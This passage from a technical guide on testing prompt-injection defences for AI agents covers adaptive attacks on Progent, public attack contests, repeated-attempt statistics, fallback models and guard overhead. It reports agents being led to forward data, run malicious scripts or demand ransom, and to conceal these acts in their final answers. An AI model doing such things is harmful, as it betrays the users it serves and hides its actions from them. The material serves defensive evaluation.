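Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks against them could hardly succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences belong to a wider class that leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate program to enforce rules on the agent's actions. In the email assistant, such a program could block forwarding outside the company, even if an attacker had made the model attempt it.

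Developers of several of these systems report almost no successful attacks. Progent, for example, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' tests. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues doubt such figures in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), because they come mostly from fixed attacks, and earlier defences also looked strong against those. When Jia and colleagues optimised attacks against two of those earlier defences, StruQ and SecAlign, the attacker's scores on the seven language tasks rose from near zero to at least 0.80 for StruQ and 0.46 for SecAlign.

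There is also reason to expect these defences to do better than detectors, which an attacker can beat by making an attack look harmless. A fixed rule blocks a forbidden action however innocent the email looks, so the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions or get the rules changed.

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for testing a defence against an attacker who knows its rules. The attacker can optimise text against those rules, forge information about where data came from, try to get the user to approve a harmful action, and look for indirect ways to leak data. Testers measure attack success, utility against the unsecured baseline, overhead, and how often the system asks the user for approval.

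The first run, much smaller than the full protocol, tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo simulations. Program code enforces Progent's rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them while the agent works. The adaptive attack targeted that language model. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Simulation | Attack success, Progent off | Progent on, standard attack | Progent on, adaptive attack | Utility under standard attack, off → on |
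|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Office suite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

Progent reduced attack success by about 84% and utility by about 40%, so it did much more than refuse tasks at random. In the office suite, however, it halved utility without preventing any attacks, because none succeeded there even with Progent off. It also needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

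The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, which could mean that Progent is robust or that the attack was poor. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that tailoring the text to the model that writes the rules made it less persuasive to the agent. They could have checked this by running the adaptive attack with Progent off, but none of their three conditions did so. They say only that the result is consistent with the hope that such defences are harder to beat. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same approach. Progent's developers had earlier tried adaptive attacks with GPT-4o as the agent and found success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

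### When an attack fails

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a defence is secure, because the method may have been unsuitable, badly tuned or stopped too early. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people and the automated search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. The search failed in nine of them, but at least one person succeeded in each of those. Testers who had run only the search would have wrongly counted nearly a third of the 29 scenarios as secure.

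A failed attack becomes better evidence if the testers can show that the attack was capable of succeeding. They can

- run it with the defence off, to confirm that it works on the unsecured baseline
- run it against a similar defence that others have already broken
- replay attacks that worked before the defence existed
- increase the budget until further effort stops helping

Developers can also release a defence so that outsiders can try to break it, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. They also advise developers to spend time attacking their own defence by hand, since its designer is often best placed to find its weak points. At best, an evaluation shows that capable people seriously tried to break the defence and failed, which doesn't prove that it is secure.

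### What people add to automated attacks

Human participants collectively broke all 29 shared scenarios, while the automated search broke 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and a single success counted as a break, while the search had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

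It is also hard to measure what a defence contributes from contest results. Nasr and colleagues ran paired challenges with and without each defence. On five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard on than with it off, and on one the success rate was 23.8% with it and 9.3% without. A filter is unlikely to make an agent that much easier to attack. Participants chose what to attempt and how often, so the people behind the two groups of submissions probably differed in skill and practice.

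A larger public contest compared models instead of defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent performed a harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the contest.

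Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were much higher when counted by scenario. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Several of the companies whose models took part helped to design the scenarios, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker gets a single message to the agent, because participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers rarely do. But the rates are averages over people of very different ability, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results, so an expert with the same information could exceed those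 rates.

Attacks found during the contest remain useful after it ends. The organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, although there were only 44 of them. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testers can therefore build a demanding fixed set by collecting attacks that beat the strongest systems. A family of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

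A company can repeat automated attacks whenever it changes the model. Shi and colleagues found their first successful attacks on Gemini by hand, but people couldn't keep up with the pace of development. A company can then use a contest or a bounty to find attacks that the automated methods missed. Anthropic offered a bounty for attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs.

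### How strong should the test attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much harder it makes an attack. Cryptographers accept a defence if breaking it would take more computation than anyone could carry out, but an attacker could rent a cluster of processors for a day. A weakness that is hard to find today may be easy to find next year, and once someone has found a working attack, others can copy it.

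A real attacker spends resources on each attempt and may get caught. Eight hundred suspicious emails to one company would probably attract attention. Shi and colleagues deliberately left rate limits and monitoring out of their tests, although both make an attacker's work harder in practice. Testing against an attacker without these limits can also make useful defences look worthless. If every product fails 90% of the time against such an attacker, the test cannot help a company choose between one that stops most casual criminals and one that stops none. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

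The cost of developing an attack protects a system when it exceeds what the attacker can expect to earn. Suppose an attack costs *C* to develop, works on a share *q* of targets and earns *V* per success. The attacker profits only after using it on more than *C*/(*qV*) targets. If *C* is $5,000, *q* is 50% and *V* is $100, that means more than 100 targets. Now suppose the supplier has a 2% chance of noticing each use, and then immediately blocks the attack everywhere. On average, the attacker gets 50 uses and earns $2,500, half of what the attack cost to develop. A framework that stops only half of all attempts could therefore deter this attacker, provided the incident team responds quickly.

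The conclusion depends on the cost of the attack, and current attacks can be cheap. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to develop a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. At that price, the attacker in the example would expect a profit from the first target. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker with only ten attempts per page compromised the web agents.

Attackers may not need access to the target to practise. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had reliably beaten agents built on one model and tried them, unchanged, on agents with the same defences but built on two other models. Average compromise rates were between 84% and 95%. Limiting how many messages a stranger can send to the company's assistant does not stop attackers from practising elsewhere.

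Testers can report results for several attackers instead of choosing one, stating each attacker's knowledge, access and budget. For the email assistant, one result could cover the stranger with a single email, and another the rival with a private copy. If the stranger succeeds 1% of the time and the rival 90%, the company still has reason to worry about strangers, because the rival could sell them the attack.

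## Repeating attacks: how many attempts, and what to count

An attacker whose first email to the assistant fails can send another. Even an identical email may work the second time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one, so it might refuse the first email but forward a file in response to the second. A test that runs each scenario once measures only how often attacks work on the first attempt.

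Testers can remove most of this randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token. This makes the test easier to reproduce, but the company may not run the model that way. An attacker could also get a different answer by changing a word in the prompt.

### Three ways to try again

An attacker who repeats an identical attack can exploit only the model's randomness. One who sends a different attack each time can also exploit gaps in what the defence recognises, and one who revises the attack after each reply can learn from failures as well. The number of attempts means little unless the report specifies which of these methods the attacker used.

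The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the effect of repeating identical attacks. It ran AgentDojo with an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the attacker five goals. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

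Averaging the success rate over all goals can hide the most serious risks. One of the five goals was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The ransom attack succeeded less often than most, but it would do far more damage. Running a malicious script was both dangerous and frequently successful. CAISI therefore recommends examining the success rate for each goal as well as the average.

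Using better attacks can raise the success rate more than repeating the same ones. In a separate test, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the same model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks had a success rate of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest standard attack.

### What independent attempts would achieve

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts then has the same form as the chance of a false alarm during a task with many tool outputs:

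1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 100 attempts. The table compares the results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Reported success | Predicted from *p* = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

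The prediction is far too high at 100 attempts, probably because some scenarios are easier to breach than others. Suppose attempts succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never succeed in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the attacker succeeds in about 34% of scenarios within 10 attempts and 63% within 100, very close to the reported figures. Extra attempts don't help in scenarios that the attacker has already breached or can't breach. Whenever success rates differ between scenarios, putting their average into the formula overstates the effect of repetition. Similar attacks also tend to fail together, so attempts within a scenario may not be independent.

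CAISI's result has the same pattern. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, but the success rate rose only to 80%. The agent must have consistently resisted some of the attacks.

A test with 100 attempts can't show that 37% of the scenarios are safe from Opus 4.5's attackers. If attempts in those scenarios succeeded once in 10,000 times instead of never, the results up to 100 attempts would look almost the same, but after 10,000 attempts the attacker would have breached about 86% of all scenarios.

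### How much does revising the attack add?

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested language models that attacked other language models over successive rounds. The attacking model saw each reply and could change its approach. The defending model treated every message as a new conversation, so earlier attempts couldn't make it more cautious. Across 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds.

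Some of this increase may come from having more attempts, not from learning. If a first message succeeds 1% of the time, 15 independent first messages would include at least one success up to 14% of the time, which is within the range the study found. A useful control would give the attacker 15 fresh starts without showing it any replies. The difference between that result and the adaptive one would measure how much the replies helped the attacker.

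Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Testers with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by dividing it between several attackers than by giving one attacker more rounds.

### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

Developers often publish the results of repeated attacks in a system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports attack success both as a share of attempts (the attempt rate) and as the share of scenarios with at least one success (the scenario rate). Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and the prompt-injection tests used Fable, the version open to the public. (In November Anthropic released successors to both, as it announced in Anthropic's *Introducing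 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

In the coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The testers ran each model with and without injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. All the models in the table wrote out their reasoning before answering, which is called "thinking".

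| Model | Attempt rate, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Attempt rate, probes | Scenarios breached, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes prevented 78% of the successful attempts but reduced the number of breached scenarios by only 42%. The attempt rate matters more when the attacker is a stranger who sends the company one email, while the scenario rate matters more when the attacker is a rival who can try 200 versions. The attempt rate also matters for mass mailings, because someone who sends an email to a thousand similar assistants can expect one success even if the rate is only 0.1%.

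Gray Swan also ran a stronger version of Shade with longer training and more varied attacks. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of its attempts succeeded without probes and 12.80% with them, but it breached 38 scenarios without probes and 36 with them. After 200 attempts by an attacker this strong, the share of scenarios breached is too close to its maximum to show what the probes contribute. The shares after 1, 10 and 50 attempts would show the probes' effect more clearly.

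The change of attacker also reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 had a much lower attempt rate than Fable 5.1 against the older Shade, but a much higher one (90.93%) against the stronger attacker.

A test with many attempts may still report only the share of attempts that succeeded, which leaves unclear how many environments were breached. For its browser extension, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If the successes were concentrated in a few environments, the attacker might have breached only 1% or 2% of them. If every attempt had the same 1.4% chance, the attacker would have breached about 76%.

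### How many attempts would a real attacker get?

Anthropic calls its 200-attempt test deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the exact deployment and risk discovery with each attempt. The number of attempts they get depends partly on the framework's detection and response.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure gets the attacker blocked with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

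*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p*) and each failure has a 5% chance of being noticed and getting the attacker blocked (*d*), an attacker who never gives up succeeds only 17% of the time. If nobody notices the failures, the same attacker eventually succeeds. Blocking works only if the attacker can't return under another name.

### When another model answers

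Fable 5.1's high attempt rate in the coding tests came almost entirely from a different model. Classifiers screen Fable's requests for possible misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and can pass a suspicious request to an older model. In the coding tests, that older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks on those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369, and none of those attacks succeeded.

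An earlier test supports this explanation. Shade succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. But the 369 failures don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack that went to Opus 4.8. The classifiers decided which requests Fable answered, so those requests may have contained attacks that were easier to resist.

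In the browser tests, older models answered about 16% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. On another Gray Swan benchmark, passing requests to an older model made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs with the older model and 4 of 5,471 with Fable 5.1, less than 0.1% in both cases.

So a safeguard against one danger had increased another. A coding test of Fable 5.1 alone could have found an attack success rate near zero, even though users would have received a system with a rate of 9%. Testing only the older model would also have been misleading, because it answers only some requests. Testers have to run the whole system with the safeguards that users will have, and record which model gave each answer. For the email assistant, that includes any backup model that takes over when the main one is busy or unavailable. The classifiers'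 false alarms matter too, because they send harmless work to the older model.

### Comparing one report with another

In July, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. The benchmark, which draws on attacks from public contests, changed between the two results, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 got worse. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, for a total of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The September results were also the first to include answers from fallback models.

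Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the September version, a success rate about four fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same attacks. The rate seems to be only half lower when compared with Opus 5's July figure, but that figure comes from different attacks.

Comparisons between companies need similar care. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with their misuse classifiers but without their injection probes. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have extra safeguards. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants had targeted, since attacks designed for one model tend to work better on it.

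Even a label such as "without thinking" can be wrong. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs with that label had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. Thinking can make a large difference to the results. In the corrected computer-use tests, where an agent operates a screen, Opus 5's attempt rate was 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without.

Results also depend on how the attack text reaches the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt-injection tests. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is weaker than Opus 5 against instructions in text that users paste in themselves. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks made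 directly through chat and higher rates for those made through tools and outside content. A company whose staff often paste emails into the assistant needs to test pasted text separately, because repeating attacks through web pages won't reveal a weakness there.

### How uncertain are the results?

When no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which also gives the limit for a detector that raises no false alarms. It follows from the formula for repeated attempts, because the chance that every trial fails, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

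The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 new scenarios would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of those the agent will meet in use, but test developers usually choose scenarios by hand.

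Repeating attempts doesn't make up for having few scenarios, because attempts in the same scenario tend to have similar results. In Anthropic's browser tests, the attacker made 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without the injection safeguards, 29 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 2.64% of all attempts. If attempts had been independent, that rate would have produced successes in about 26 scenarios, but only 10 scenarios had any.

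The 95% margin of error on the attempt rate is about 0.9 percentage points either way if testers treat all 1,100 attempts as independent, but at least 1.6 points if they allow for the clustering. The 1,100 attempts therefore estimate this rate no more precisely than about 400 independent ones would. With the strongest safeguards on, no attempt succeeded, so the upper limit for the share of vulnerable scenarios is 3/110, or 2.7%. Using 3/1,100 would give a misleadingly low limit of 0.27%.

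Small sets of scenarios can make percentages look more precise than they are. VentureBeat reports that in computer-use tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker with 200 attempts had a success rate of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14 scenarios. If the earlier tests did too, the improvement of more than 21 points comes from three scenarios.

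Chance can make a defence seem harmful. In the coding tests of Sonnet 5 with thinking off, the older Shade breached four scenarios without probes and seven with them. The share of attempts that succeeded also rose, from 0.15% to 0.20%, which is about four extra successes in 8,000 attempts. These increases are more likely due to chance than to the probes helping the attacker.

Two systems with similar average attack success rates may have different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues found overall success rates of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4, which they regard as equivalent. In one scenario, however, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The study's 945 transcripts include 15 per defending model in each scenario, so these rates probably represent nine successes out of 15 and one out of 15. The 95% intervals are wide (36% to 80% for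 Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4), but they don't overlap. Testers who compare results across 21 scenarios will sometimes find a large difference by chance, so they should rerun the scenarios with the largest differences.

Repeating attacks magnifies the effect of errors by the grader, the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose the grader wrongly reports a success in one of every 1,000 failed attempts. This raises the measured success rate per attempt by at most 0.1 percentage points. But over 200 attempts, a scenario that the attacker never breached has an 18% chance of at least one false success. Among 40 such scenarios, about seven would appear breached. Testers should therefore check the records of reported successes in each apparently breached scenario until they find a real one or have checked them all.

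A grader that misses a tenth of successful attempts lowers the attempt rate by a tenth, but it hardly changes the scenario rate if most breached scenarios contain several successes. It can still miss a breach in a scenario where only one attempt worked.

### A protocol for repeated attacks

Testers should settle the following points before they see any results. Otherwise they could, even without meaning to, choose the number of attempts that makes the defence look best.

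- **Number of attempts (*k*).** Take it from the threat model. For the email assistant, *k* might be 1 for a stranger, 10 for a persistent one and 200 for the rival.
- **Kind of repetition.** State whether the attacker repeats one attack, tries different ones or revises them, and what the attacker sees after each attempt.
- **Settings.** Record the model version, randomness, thinking, safeguards and fallback models. Check the logs to confirm that the system actually used those settings.
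- **Seeds.** A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. Use a different one for each attempt, and the same list with the defence on and off. Some hosted models don't accept seeds, in which case the testers need to repeat the whole comparison to see how much it varies.
- **Stopping rule.** Decide whether to stop at the first success in a scenario or make all *k* attempts.

The stopping rule can greatly change the attempt rate. If half of all attempts succeed in one scenario and none succeed in another, 200 attempts at each produce about 100 successes in 400 attempts, an attempt rate of 25%. If testers instead stop at the first success, they make about two attempts in the first scenario and 200 in the second, and the attempt rate is about 0.5%. The scenario rate is 50% in both cases.

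Making all the attempts has another advantage when the attacker doesn't learn from one attempt to the next. From *n* attempts in a scenario, *c* of them successful, testers can estimate the chance of a breach within any smaller number *k* as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With 10 successes in 200 attempts, for example, the estimated chance of a breach within 10 attempts is 41%. Averaging these estimates over all scenarios gives the scenario rate for each *k* without any new runs. An attacker who revises each attack needs separate runs, because the order of the attempts matters.

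Testers can then report both the attempt rate and the scenario rate, with the defence off and on, and calculate margins of error from the variation between scenarios. Here are invented results for the email assistant, from 40 scenarios with 200 attempts in each.

| | Framework off | Framework on |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 30% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios breached within 10 attempts | 31 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
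| Scenarios breached within 200 attempts | 36 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

The framework stops a single email from a stranger nearly every time, but the rival who makes 200 attempts still gets through in almost a quarter of the scenarios.

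## Measuring the cost in training, computation and delay

The company pays for the email assistant's framework even when nobody attacks. Some of the cost comes before the framework ever runs, when a developer trains the hardened model. The rest comes with use, as extra computation, delay, memory and work for staff. If a request takes an average time *T*_off with the defence off and *T*_on with it on, then

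relative overhead = (*T*_on / *T*_off − 1) × 100%

Testers should report the added time as well as the percentage. A filter that takes 50 milliseconds (ms) adds 50% to a 100 ms request, but only 0.5% to an agent's ten-second task.

### A fair comparison

Testers have to keep the hardware and the number of simultaneous users the same when they compare response times with an unsecured baseline. They discard the first few requests after a start as a warm-up, because these are slow while the program loads the model and fills its caches. They then repeat the timings, alternating between defence off and defence on, because a machine's speed can drift during the test.

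*PGuard* (2026) follows most of this procedure. Its guard looks for signs of harmful content in the internal calculations of the model it protects, so it doesn't need a second large model. The developers ran each model with and without the guard on the same machine, sending 256 requests per run, eight at a time, and alternated the order over four rounds. The guard increased the time to the first token by at most 3.6% and the time for each later token by at most 3.1%. In one comparison, the model was 0.9% faster per token with the guard on. Extra work can't speed a model up, so differences of about one percentage point are probably noise. The developers also chose the best combination of optimisations for each model. Without those optimisations, one version of the guard reduced tokens per second by about 5% instead of 2%.

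A defence's relative overhead depends on the baseline. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that re-runs parts of an agent's task to find out whether outside text caused an action. On harmless tasks, it raised the average time from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds, a factor of 2.2. On attacked tasks, it added more seconds, raising the average from 26.4 to 50.1, but the factor was 1.9. An undefended agent under attack may do the attacker's work as well as the user's, which lengthens the baseline time and lowers the ratio. The tasks may also explain part of the difference, because the attacked ones all came from AgentDojo's office suite. Most real traffic is harmless, so the ratio for harmless tasks is a better guide to the overhead in normal use.

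A defence can save time mainly by cutting work short, as the detector PIGuard did in tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports 6.7 seconds per task with PIGuard and 11.5 seconds with no defence, but the agent completed only 11% of users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 33% without it. Dividing the time per task by the share of tasks completed gives about 61 seconds per completed task with PIGuard and 35 seconds without it.

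### Training

Adversarial training makes new attacks against a model while it learns, and trains the model to resist them. With an image classifier, the trainer changes the pixels of each picture in *K* small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error. Every step needs one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes how the error depends on the pixels. The trainer then needs one more forward and backward pass to update the model itself. Ordinary training needs only that last pair, so

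cost of adversarial training / cost of ordinary training ≈ (*K* + 1) / 1

With *K* = 7, a common choice, training takes about eight times as long. The ratio is approximate because some steps, such as loading the data, happen only once per update.

Adversarial training can save computation by using each backward pass twice. A single pass computes how the error depends on both the pixels and the model's parameters, so the trainer can update both at once. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained this way on each batch of pictures several times and reduced the number of passes through the data by the same factor. On two sets of small images, the resulting models were about as robust as those from the standard method, and training was 7 to 30 times faster than with other strong methods.

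Using a single attack step also lowers the ratio, from eight to two. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) spent six minutes training a small image classifier that was right 45% of the time under attack. The earlier "free" method had taken ten hours to reach that accuracy, but much of the difference came from techniques that speed up any training. One-step training can fail suddenly, leaving a model that resists one-step attacks but almost no others.

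Language models are harder to train this way because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. Searching for an effective attack text may take hundreds of passes. If it takes 500, finding a new attack for every update would require about 501 times the ordinary computation. Reusing each attack in 100 updates reduces this to 1 + 500/100, or six times the ordinary amount, but the attacks then don't adapt as the model changes. Developers can instead alter the numbers that represent the words inside the model. These numbers can change in small steps, so the (*K* + 1) formula applies again, but the altered numbers may not match any text an attacker could send.

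Fine-tuning on attacks written in advance avoids the search, and the finished model takes little extra computation to run. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) compared the fine-tuned defence SecAlign with the model it was built on, Llama 3.1 8B. Average time per task was 28.5 seconds with the defence and 28.0 without, and the defended agent used slightly fewer tokens. The computation used for training is small per request when spread over millions of requests, but the developer has to repeat the training for each new model.

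Differentially private training protects against a different threat, the recovery of training data from the finished model. It limits how much any single training example can influence the model. For each update, the trainer computes a separate gradient (how that example would change the parameters) for every example, shortens any gradient longer than a limit *C*, sums the gradients, and adds random noise.

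Ordinary training needs only the average gradient, whereas storing a separate gradient for each example takes much more memory. For a model with eight billion parameters, one gradient at two bytes per parameter fills 16 gigabytes (GB), and 32 of them fill 512 GB. Trainers can avoid storing them by running the backward pass twice, once to measure the gradients' lengths and once to add up the shortened gradients. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, each update then requires five units of computation instead of three, or about 1.7 times as much.

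The noise also makes the model less accurate. If its standard deviation is σ*C* and the batch has *B* examples, the noise in the average gradient is σ*C*/*B*. Larger batches therefore reduce this noise but need more computation per update. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google judged it about as capable as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

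### Where a filter sits

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a user waits twice, once for the answer to begin and again for it to finish. The time to first token measures the wait for it to begin. For an answer of *N* tokens,

total time = time to first token + (*N* − 1) × time per later token

Throughput is the number of requests or tokens a system handles per second. It matters more than delay to whoever pays for the hardware.

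The same check can add very different delays depending on where it runs. Suppose the email assistant shows the first word of a reply after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 2 seconds, and the check needs 0.2 seconds of computation in total.

| Where the check runs | First word | Last word | If the check finds an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | – |
| Before the model, on the email | 0.7 s | 2.2 s | The model never reads the email |
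| Beside the model, on the email | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | The model has done 0.2 s of wasted work |
| During output, on each new word | 0.5 s | 2.2 s | The user may have seen part of the reply |
| After output, on the whole reply | 2.2 s | 2.2 s | The user sees nothing, but the model has done all the work |

Running the check at the same time as the model adds no delay as long as the check finishes before the first word is ready. If the first word is ready after 0.5 seconds and the check takes 0.8 seconds, the system has to hold the word back for 0.3 seconds. An agent must also wait for the result before it acts, because it could otherwise forward a file while the check is still running. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. The framework checks each request before the agent starts and each answer before the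 user sees it, so both checks add to the wait.

A check that adds no delay still uses hardware. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested guards for models that compute on encrypted data. Running a guard beside the model added nothing to the response time, but the guard occupied a second graphics processor and about 140 GB of its memory. When the model and the guard shared the encrypted data, the guard needed no extra memory for it, but the system could handle only eight requests at once instead of sixteen.

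The delay from checks during output adds up over a long answer. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports about 2.3 ms of extra time per generated token, or more than a second for a 500-token answer. The measurement leaves out network communication and the conversion of text into tokens, so users would wait longer than it suggests. But checking during output can also save computation by stopping a harmful answer early. Of the unsafe answers that *PGuard* detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text.

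### Averages and slow cases

Percentiles describe the spread of delays. Half of all requests finish within the median time, 95% within the 95th percentile and 99% within the 99th. *Gate AI* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own product, shows why an average can't replace percentiles. The product sends every request through a quick filter and about 10% through a second analysis as well.

| | Delay |
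|---|---|
| Median | 53 ms |
| 90th percentile | 60 ms |
| 95th percentile | 571 ms |
| 99th percentile | 612 ms |

The average must be about 110 ms, but hardly any request has a delay close to that. Nine users in ten wait about half the average, and the other waits more than five times the average. A supplier could also quote the 90th percentile, which would leave out the delay from the second analysis.

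Adding up the times of a filter's components can also hide slow cases. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the components of one filter took 38 ms in total, but its end-to-end time had a median of 41 ms, a mean of 53 ms and a 99th percentile of 326 ms.

The chance of at least one slow check grows with the number of checks in an agent's task, just as the chance of a false alarm does. With 20 independent checks, about 18% of tasks will include at least one delay above the 99th percentile. Measuring the 99th percentile takes many requests, because a run of 256 has only two or three above it and one unusually slow request can change the result.

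### What guard models cost

Small guard models can be very fast. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that its smallest model took 7.8 ms per input and used 1 GB of memory when handling one input at a time on an Nvidia H100, a powerful graphics processor. It lists more than 57 ms for two larger guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and 26 to 36 ms for GuardReasoner, which can need 78 GB, but those three results come from other papers. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it decides, so it should be slower than a similar guard that doesn't. Its low figure probably reflects different test conditions.

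In tests on shared hardware, larger guards and guards that reason took longer. The direct classifiers that *RealGuard* (2026) used for comparison took 29 ms with one billion parameters, 50 ms with three billion and 68 ms with eight billion. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) timed a guard that generates arguments both for and against a prompt's safety at 664 ms per prompt on one H100, ten times as long as a guard that didn't reason.

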